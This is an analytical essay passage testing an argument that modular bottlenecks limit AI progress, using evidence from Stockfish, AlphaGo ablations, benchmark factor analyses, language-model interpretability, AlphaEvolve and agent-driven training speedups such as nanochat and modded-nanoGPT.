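One early adjustment was to keep the old hand-written formula for positions in which one side was far ahead in pieces. These positions are usually easy to judge, so a quick evaluation is good enough. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that this made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 points. In version 16.1, the Stockfish developers replaced the formula with a second, smaller network for these positions. They removed that network too in Stockfish 19, because it had led to poor play in some positions.

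The network also reduced the value of another component. Stockfish can look up endgames in tablebases, which are databases of solved positions with only a few pieces left. In the project's tests, tablebases for up to six pieces added about 16 points to version 11, 7 points to version 12 and under 3 points to version 15. The better evaluation had partly replaced the tablebases, as the economic reply to Maxwell describes.

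Later progress came from many improvements to both modules. Stockfish 13 gained at least 35 points from a retrained network, faster network code and a better search. Stockfish 14 had a new network design and used training data from Leela Chess Zero, a rival program built around a larger neural network. The developers reported gains over the previous major version of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17, up to 46 for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, the last two both released in 2026. Replacing the evaluation gave one large jump and a new component to refine, and progress then returned to smaller steps.

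Elo points are hard to compare with the speedups in Maxwell's argument, but the developers also measured how much extra thinking time an old version needs to match a newer one. Version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 in fast games and about 16 times as long in slower ones. Three years of software changes therefore improved play at least as much as a sixfold increase in computing speed would have.

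### Why the gain exceeds the time saved

Under Amdahl's law, the share of running time a component takes limits the gain from speeding it up. The new evaluation was slower than the old one, so the law would have predicted a weaker program.

The calculation fails because it assumes that the improved component produces the same results as before and leaves the other components with the same work. Stockfish's network produced different results. When the evaluation misjudges a position, the search may discard a good line or use millions of steps on a bad one. With a better evaluation, the search uses more of its steps on lines that matter, so it becomes more productive without any change to its code.

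A more reliable evaluation may also let programmers discard lines more aggressively. In one test from the starting position, the last version with the old formula examined 647 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 40 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Version 12 examined 794 million, and version 17 examined 41 million. The network alone evidently did not make the search smaller, and the number of positions examined had already been falling before 2020. Some of the later reduction must come from better search methods, and we can't tell from these figures how much the network contributed.

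### AlphaGo with parts removed

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Its designers tested its components separately and in combination. These results, and those for its 2017 successor, are old, but few later systems have had their parts compared so clearly.

AlphaGo's search relied on three components. A policy network, trained on the moves of strong human players, suggested promising moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. Random playouts gave a second estimate by finishing the game quickly with a crude move-picker, which took 2 millionths of a second per move compared with 3 thousandths for the policy network. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest value of

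Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tried moves with a high P early, and their bonus shrank as results accumulated. At the end of each line of play, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a playout.

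Silver and colleagues gave every variant the same hardware and five seconds per move:

| Components in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |

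Adding one component to the other two raised the rating by 474 to 813 points. The smallest gain corresponds to an expected score of 94% against the version without that component. By comparison, using 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs raised the rating by only 250 points.

How much each component contributed depended on the others, so no fixed percentage can describe a component's contribution to a system like this. Adding playouts to the value network gained 422 points without the policy network and 713 with it. The policy network led the search to better positions, which made it more worthwhile to evaluate them accurately. Adding the value network to playouts gained 620 points without the policy network but only 474 with it, so the value and policy networks partly did the same job.

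The exact figures need some caution. In the variants without a policy network, the designers had replaced it with a simpler, worse method of suggesting moves. Some pairs of variants also played few games. The version with a policy network and playouts was rated 239 points above the one with policy and value networks, so it should have won about 80% of their games, but it won only 61%.

A component that was stronger on its own could make AlphaGo weaker. The designers improved a larger policy network by having it judge each position in eight rotations and reflections and averaging the answers. Without search, this version won 69% of its games against the standard policy network. Inside AlphaGo, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions. The designers also trained a policy network further by having it play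 against earlier versions of itself. It beat the original in more than 80% of games but worked less well in the full program. They suspected that it concentrated on a single best move, whereas the search worked better with a range of good candidates.

### Merging two networks into one

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, learned only by playing against itself, used no playouts, and had a single network that both suggested moves and estimated the winner. To find out how much the new network design contributed, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared four designs trained on the same set of games. Each design used either separate networks for the two tasks or one merged network, and either the older layer design or a newer "residual" one, in which each block of layers adds a correction to what it receives.

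The residual design gained over 600 rating points, and merging the networks gained about another 600. A lead of 600 points corresponds to an expected score of 97%. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at estimating the winner. Using one network instead of two saved computation, but the designers thought it more important that training for both tasks made the network learn features of the position useful for both.

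This result complicates the case for modules. Separate parts are easier to replace, as Stockfish shows, but this program became much stronger when its designers merged two of them. They kept the network and the search separate, and the search remained essential. The final network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves by itself and 5,185 with the search.

### When changing one part disturbs others

Stockfish's evaluation was easy to replace because it exchanges so little information with the rest of the program. Many components are harder to separate. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, final version 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modelled what happens when changing one component also changes those connected to it.

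In the model, a technology has a number of components, each with a cost, and the total cost is their sum. Each component affects d components, counting itself. Inventors pick one at random and draw new random costs for all d of them. They keep the change only if these components together have become cheaper. After many attempts, the total cost falls according to

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component.

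Suppose γ is 1. If components don't affect one another, d is 1, and a tenfold reduction in cost takes about 10 times as many attempts. If each component affects two others, d is 3, and the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many, because random changes to several components at once rarely lower their total cost. When a component's cost is a tenth of the highest possible value, a random replacement is cheaper 10% of the time. When three connected components have each reached that level, replacing all three at random lowers their total cost only 0.45% of the time.

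The exponent does not depend on the total number of components. Having more components delays steady progress but does not change its long-run rate, so in this model Maxwell's dozens of modules would matter less than the connections between them. If some components have more connections than others, the one that is hardest to improve eventually determines the overall rate, and progress tends to come in rare, large steps. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, a later empirical study, also concluded that interactions between parts slow progress.

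A competent designer would probably have less difficulty than the model predicts. McNerney and colleagues point out that the inventors in their model try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and that real engineers can also redesign the connections. Training a neural network adjusts millions of connected numbers together, each in the direction that reduces the error, rather than searching at random. This helps explain how AlphaGo Zero could gain from closer connections. An AI that redesigned itself by informed methods would slow down less than the formula predicts, but it would still have to check whether changing one part had damaged another.

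### The advantage of a single goal

That check is unusually easy in a game. The 60,000 test games measured the gain from Stockfish's network to within about 2 Elo points, and the developers could trust the result because every component of a chess program serves the same goal, winning. The rules also never change. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was unclear how far its method would carry over to other problems. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported his remark and contrasted Go's defined rules with a busy street, where a self-driving car has to cope with unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows. A general AI has many goals and no single score, so a new component might make it better at programming but worse at medical advice, and its designers would have to test for both.

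## Language models: how separable their abilities and parts are

Large language models are the networks behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Because they write, program, translate and do mathematics, they are a better test case than game programs for an old disagreement about what a general AI would contain.

When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Robin Hanson argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that a system that does a wide range of tasks well "probably needs thousands of good modules", and that one that innovated much better than its rivals would need much better versions of all of them. He considered "intelligence" only a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is "no one place to improve it". In nine years of AI research, Hanson had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

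Eliezer Yudkowsky expected general ability to have a comparatively simple core. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he recalled arguing that humans had "an architectural improvement over chimpanzees that counted for a lot". AlphaGo Zero seemed to support this view, since it beat its more complicated predecessors while ignoring human Go knowledge. The encyclopedia entry *general intelligence* explains the reasoning behind such a core. Forging a sword and steering a ship both require planning in stages and correcting one's movements, so a brain that gets better at these shared subproblems gets better at both crafts, and at many others.

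Yudkowsky gave a small mathematical example of a general component in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone who always predicts heads with a probability of 73% does well with only one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead sets the probability of heads at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. The same short rule adapts to any bias, though it can't detect a pattern such as strict alternation, which a person would soon notice. Some methods of prediction are therefore more general than others, and replacing a narrow one with a general one improves performance in many situations at once. The example suits language models well, because developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text.

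A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that improving a simple core would look, in Hanson's terms, like improving all the modules at once. The disagreement is therefore about the first of the three claims behind Maxwell's argument, that intelligence has modules that need separate improvement.

### One general factor across many models

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks. After running many models on the same benchmarks, researchers can calculate how much of the variation in scores a single number per model would account for, as psychologists do with people's test scores.

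*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve, including four that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks on a computer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. Unlike the others, *CogBattery* (2026) uses tasks that resemble the ones psychologists give to people.

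| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Human-style cognitive tasks | 39% |

A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Two more analyses fall within the same range. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the general factor's share at almost 70%, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) puts it at about half. On ordinary benchmarks, the general factor's share is usually larger than the roughly 40% typical of people. A benchmark's subject matters surprisingly little. In Epoch AI's *benchmark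 correlations*, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.79 when they belong to the same category and 0.68 when they don't.

Part of this factor is progress over time. A new model beats one from three years earlier at nearly everything because its developers had more computing power, better data and better methods. Krakauer compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date, and the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, looking only at the variation that benchmarks have in common, and the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few configurations, though, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Even after these corrections, a model that is unusually good for its age at one thing tends to be unusually good at others.

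### Why the factor does not settle the disagreement

Hanson remarked in passing that a general factor would appear even if modules varied independently, because most tasks use many modules. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model contains 1,000 modules whose qualities are unrelated, and each benchmark depends on a random 70% of them. Scores on any two benchmarks then correlate at about 0.7 because the benchmarks share many modules. Across twelve benchmarks, one factor accounts for about 73% of the variation, much as it does for real models. Yet improving any single module would hardly change the scores.

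The other side doesn't rely on the factor either. According to *general intelligence*, differences within a species are the wrong thing to study. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane would ask how birds fly at all, and would learn little from a "Fly-Q" that ranked pigeons by how well they fly.

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Both cases produce nearly the same scores. To tell them apart, researchers would have to improve a single ability and see whether the others improved too.

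Developers come close to upgrading single abilities when they concentrate on different things. Besides a general factor in models' scores, Epoch AI found a second pattern, which was strongest in Anthropic's Claude models. These models were good at carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit apparently did not spread to every other ability. Epoch AI considered this only weak evidence that abilities rise together because developers work on many of them at once, since the second pattern was barely stronger than chance would produce. Developers were also spending heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if every ability improved together.

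Zhu found another sign that language models have several abilities by predicting scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. Three factors explained 81% of the differences between models, compared with 77% for a single average. This advantage is small, and it is somewhat fragile because it reversed under another family of statistical methods.

After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found two clusters of tests, one covering hard mathematics and science, the other programming and school arithmetic. Models that did better than expected in one cluster tended to do worse in the other. Some of that opposition comes from the method, because removing an evenly weighted general factor from five tests forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The positive correlations within each cluster, 0.59 and 0.53, are more informative,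 though they come from only 19 models. Krakauer also suggests that the general factor weakened when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but that comparison includes only four such models.

### Weaknesses that all models share

Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it cannot detect a weakness that all of them have. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Language, general knowledge and social understanding are among the strongest, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects are among the weakest. Some systems are stronger overall than others, but their abilities rank in largely the same order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such capabilities "jagged" because leading systems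 match experts on many professional and scientific tests but still fail at some basic tasks.

Shared weaknesses of this kind matter more to Maxwell's argument than the size of the general factor. If a job requires both knowledge and planning, and every model plans badly, more knowledge will not help much, as in the O-ring model.

Abilities may also be grouped differently in models than in people. In *CogBattery*, tests of working memory correlate at 0.32 among people but at only 0.08 among models, and unreliable measurement does not explain the gap. A model's score on one such test is therefore a poor predictor of its scores on the others. An engineer trying to upgrade a model's "working memory" might find no single component to work on.

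### One layer design, repeated

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A layer updates these lists in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately with thousands of simple units called neurons. If x is a token's list of numbers, the MLP changes it to

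x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here aᵢ is the strength of neuron i's response to x, and wᵢ is that neuron's list of numbers, fixed after training. The next layer does the same to the result with its own neurons. Adding to x in this way is called a "residual" design, which also strengthened AlphaGo Zero.

A large model may have 80 layers of the same size, each taking about 1.25% of the computing time. Under Amdahl's law, making one layer infinitely fast would speed up the stack by only 1.3%, so Maxwell's premise of an even load is nearly true of a transformer. But engineers design the layer once and use it 80 times, so they can apply a better kind of neuron or a faster multiplication routine to every layer at once.

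The layers share a design, but training gives each one different numbers, so a better design improves nothing until a model is trained with it. The shared design also makes Hanson's remark about architecture less reassuring than it was in 2014. Getting many details right still matters, but some of those details now apply to every task a model does.

### Disabling units, layers and experts

An ablation is an experiment that disables a component to measure what it contributed. Disabling a component is the artificial counterpart of a brain injury, and researchers can repeat it on thousands of parts of the same model.

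In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to find units in language models that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. When they disabled those units, the models did much worse on language tests, but disabling randomly chosen units had no such effect. They also looked for units that specialize in reasoning or in understanding other people, and found them in some models but not in others, so training evidently does not always divide these abilities in the same way.

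Whole layers can specialize too. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training and Invariant after Post-Training* (2025), Aadim Nepal and colleagues removed layers one at a time. Removing certain layers cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 80% but reduced factual recall much less. The same layers remained important after several kinds of further training.

Other layers are nearly dispensable. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers from openly available models, then briefly retrained the remaining layers. They could remove up to half the layers from some models before scores on common question-answering tests fell much. Either the remaining layers compensated for the missing ones, or the missing ones had contributed little to those scores.

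Many recent models look more modular because each layer contains a set of alternative MLPs called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for every token. Despite the name, *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. Zunhai Su and colleagues found a different sort of specialization in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025). Removing just three of the 6,144 experts in one Qwen model made it produce repetitive and uninformative text. All the model's work depended on those three experts, not just its work on one subject such as chemistry.

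These experiments show that some parts are specialized and that a few are indispensable. They don't show that improving an indispensable part would make the model better, because a part can be necessary without limiting how well the model performs.

Attempts to remove specific knowledge from a language model suggest that its contents are hard to separate. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, while leaving the rest intact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

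### What single neurons do

For years, most researchers thought single neurons were too confusing to study because each one responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review). In language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately.

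Cammarata, of Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

More systematic studies support parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be traced using as few neurons as the artificial units that researchers had been extracting with a second network. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper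 and the author of the fourth Gospel, but helps produce the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Neurons also seem to work in small groups. In an experiment for Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen for each token. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grew about twentyfold.

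A neuron with one describable job would count as a module for Barrett and Kurzban, who require only functional specialization. It would not count for Fodor, because every neuron takes its input from a list of numbers that many earlier neurons have contributed to. It is also much too small to be the kind of module Hanson and Maxwell had in mind. Adding the word "John" is not an ability, and a model might use that neuron to answer questions about computing, religion or pop music. We can therefore conclude from legible neurons that the smallest parts have jobs, but not that programming or planning occupies a part of its own.

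Shone and Dunlap's work on facts is more relevant to the argument because it concerns whether parts can replace one another. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. If one neuron fails, others on a different path can often still supply the answer. In a system built like this, very few single neurons can be bottlenecks, and improving just one can't accomplish much.

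### The model and the software around it

A finished AI product is easier to separate into parts than a neural network. Besides the model, it contains ordinary software that gives the model instructions, lets it use tools, stores notes and controls when it tries again. Developers can replace either the model or the software and leave the other as it is.

The software around a model can greatly affect its score, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the model scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model was evidently capable of a perfect score, and the software in the standard setup had limited it. These two figures don't show whether the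 adapted setup would help other companies' models as much.

A comparison that varied both components gave a more complicated answer. CORE-Bench asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. For *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran Anthropic's models with two programs, their own CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code:

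| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

For a developer using the older model with CORE-Agent, replacing only the model or only the software would have lowered the score by 9 points. Replacing both raised it by 27 points, and the new combination reached 95% after the researchers corrected grading errors. With only 45 tasks, each 9-point fall represents four tasks and could be chance, but the 27-point gain is too large for that. The value of one component depended on the other, as in the O-ring model and with AlphaGo's networks.

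Developers can also build a pipeline in which one call to a model drafts an answer, a second criticizes it and a third revises it. Lingjiao Chen, Jared Quincy Davis and colleagues asked in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) whether each step should use a different model. Ten models and three steps give 1,000 combinations. Their method improves the choice for one step at a time, using another model to judge how well each candidate does that step. This works because a better result in one step usually improves the final result, or at least does not harm it. Accuracy was 5 to 70% higher than when the same model did every step.

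The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and a single current model may be better at all three steps than any of them. Still, the result shows that where one model is weak, a developer can substitute another without waiting for the first to be improved.

Dividing work in this way has limits. Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes an argument that many complex tasks don't split neatly into subtasks, and that services which need similar faculties are more efficient as a single system. Epoch AI noted that by 2025 most developers were trying to build one model that could do everything, though a few prominent specialized models remained, mostly for programming.

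### Which of the three claims hold

Maxwell's first claim, that intelligence has modules, is true of complete products but only partly true of the models inside them. A product has clearly separate components, and replacing one can improve the product greatly or even make it worse. Training creates specialized units and layers inside a model, but the same layer design is used for every task, and many parts contribute to each answer. Hanson was right that broad ability needs a great many specialized parts, but wrong to infer that people would have to build and improve them one by one, since training adjusts them all together. Yudkowsky's simple core looks more plausible as a description of the design and training method than of the finished network, which contains an enormous amount of learned detail.

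The second claim, that the computation is spread evenly, is roughly true of a transformer's layers. But the consequence Maxwell expected does not follow, because a faster routine or better design can apply to all the layers at once. The scores in these studies do not show how a complete product's running time divides between the model and its software.

The third claim, that modules cannot replace one another, is the weakest. Models often retain facts after losing a neuron, some models can work without many of their layers, and a developer can assign one step of a pipeline to a better model. But no other part of the model compensated when the three Qwen experts were removed, and switching models within a pipeline cannot fix a weakness, such as poor planning, that every available model shares.

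## Training a language model: one faster routine and many small changes

Engineers can change one part of a language model's training and measure how much less time or computing power the model needs to reach the same quality. Since 2025, AI systems have made some of these changes.

### One routine in Gemini's training

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite a piece of code and other software tests every new version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

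1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores the result.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions of the program from a database and gives them, with their scores, to a language model.
3. The model proposes specific edits. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a slower, more capable one occasionally supplies a better one.
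4. The scoring function runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that weak versions drop out early.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions with their scores and starts again.

The system works only where software can score the result, which excludes problems that need experiments by hand.

Google applied AlphaEvolve to a routine that multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers) during the training of Gemini, its family of language models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it was helping to train later versions of the models it runs on. The routine has to split each large multiplication into smaller ones, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to do this. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the routine became 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

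Amdahl's law accounts for the difference, and running it backwards shows how much of the training time the routine used to take. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If this saving equals 1% of the total, then

share of the total = 1% / 18.7% = 5.3%

Google DeepMind probably rounded the 1%, so the routine's true share of training time could be anywhere from about 3 to 8%. If it is 5.3%, even an infinitely fast version would shorten training by only 5.3%. Gemini's engineers were in almost the same position as Maxwell's programmer, who spends 5% of the day looking through code.

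AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while its processors are still free, which leaves those processors unusable, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

That percentage is smaller than the gain in Gemini's training, but it applies to far more computing. AlphaEvolve also achieved it differently, by improving the scheduling rule's decisions rather than its speed, much as Stockfish's developers did with their evaluation module. As a result, the rest of the system wasted less. A faster rule would have gained almost nothing, because the rule presumably takes hardly any computing time.

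A year later, Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, but it reports a much larger gain at the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and also improved the model's quality. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers, who say the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

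Klarna evidently let AlphaEvolve change much more than one routine, and experts had probably given Klarna's code less attention than they had given Gemini's. The figures for both companies come from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve.

### Twenty changes out of seven hundred

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, maintains nanochat, a free program for training small chatbots. Its contributors compete to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists how long a machine with eight H100 graphics processors takes to train a model that beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests.

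| Training time | What had changed |
|---|---|
| 168 hours | OpenAI's original training run in 2019, on 32 older chips |
| 3.04 hours | First nanochat entry, January 2026 |
| 2.91 hours | Less precise arithmetic and a slightly deeper model |
| 2.76 hours | Larger batches of text |
| 2.02 hours | Last record before the agent's changes |
| 1.80 hours | First round of changes by an AI agent, March 2026 |
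| 1.65 hours | Second round |

The early entries come from nanochat's own list. By the time of the first entry, the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000 to about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years, according to a Karpathy post quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy credited a combination of better chips, software, training methods and data.

In March 2026, Karpathy had an AI agent look for further improvements, in a setup he called "autoresearch". The agent edited 630 lines of training code, trained a small model for five minutes, checked whether the result had improved, and then tried another change. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 useful changes. Some of these corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention step and a missing penalty to keep certain numbers from growing too large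 (Bitcoin Street Journal, *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch*, 2026).

Karpathy then applied the changes together to a larger model, and the time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Twenty improvements of about 0.6% each would have had the same effect. Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different and much simpler model, not itself.

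For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanoGPT, an older competition of the same kind. The training time fell by another 8%, to 1.65 hours. In comments on the discussion site Hacker News, Karpathy said the agent had mostly adjusted settings but had also added new parts to the network. According to Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, one of these parts mixes in information from the previous token, and another subtracts the output of a middle layer. Over both rounds, training became 1.22 times as fast, partly thanks to ideas people had already tested elsewhere.

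The agent found the first 20 changes on a 12-layer model, and as a group they carried over to the 24-layer model used for the record. But the two training times do not show whether every change helped. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has also used agents to work on training records, checked its recipes by removing one component at a time. In one especially thorough round, removing harmful components improved the record by about 20 training steps. An agent that only adds changes can therefore accumulate some that have become useless or harmful.

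Some readers on Hacker News doubted that this was research. They argued that older automatic methods could have found most of the settings faster, and that a five-minute test might favour changes that help early in training but hurt later. Others asked whether the agent had merely fitted its code to one model, one dataset and one kind of chip. Karpathy replied that the agent could rewrite any part of the code and learn from earlier experiments, but agreed that without more specific instructions it tended to adjust settings.

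The 24-layer result partly answers the doubt about narrow fitting, and nanochat accepts records only for changes that should work at other depths. But a 24-layer model is still small, and the code for training a leading model is vastly longer than 630 lines. Kahn reports no results from Karpathy at the scale of a leading model, but quotes a post in which Karpathy called the work of getting there "just engineering".

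### Seventy-seven records in a public race

Contestants in modded-nanoGPT train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million adjustable numbers, until its prediction error falls to a set level. They use the same kind of machine as nanochat's contributors. The evaluation group METR (2026) examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record was about 4.6% faster than the one before.

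Gains like these can multiply because

training time = number of steps × time per step

In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the model's parameters. Muon, introduced in record 3, is a rule for making these adjustments that lets a model reach the target in fewer steps. Flash Attention 3, adopted in record 29, is a faster attention routine that shortens each step. Halving both the step count and the time per step would make training four times as fast. Amdahl's law limits the gain from a faster routine, which shortens only part of each step, but a better adjustment rule reduces the number of full steps.

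A few records gained far more than the average. Record 12 saved 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released library for computing attention efficiently. The library was sophisticated, but the contestants did little more than switch to it. METR classed such changes as shallow, and found that shallow and moderately difficult ideas together produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas, including Muon.

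METR also sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, adapted techniques 3.0-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. Much of the race was therefore catching up with published research. A company that already uses the best published techniques cannot gain another 6.7-fold by adopting them. Contestants had to invent more as they caught up. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

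Early records came mostly from changing the network's architecture, middle ones from changing attention and the way the eight processors shared the work, and later ones increasingly from improving the adjustment rule and low-level routines. We would expect this shift if contestants kept moving on to whatever still offered the largest savings.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep. But they resembled other recent records, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

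The list of records omits failed attempts, so it does not show how much work the 31-fold gain required. It also does not show how much of the gain would remain in a model a thousand times larger. At least Muon did carry over, since it was used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Why separate gains do not simply multiply

Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They started with a small transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. The gain in the table is the factor by which the better component reduced the computing power needed.

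| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Keeping numbers in range before each part of a layer, instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW adjustment rule, instead of a simpler one | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer kind of neuron | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then reversed four improvements at once: the position of the step that keeps numbers in range, the representation of word order, the kind of neuron and the schedule. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the reverted one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

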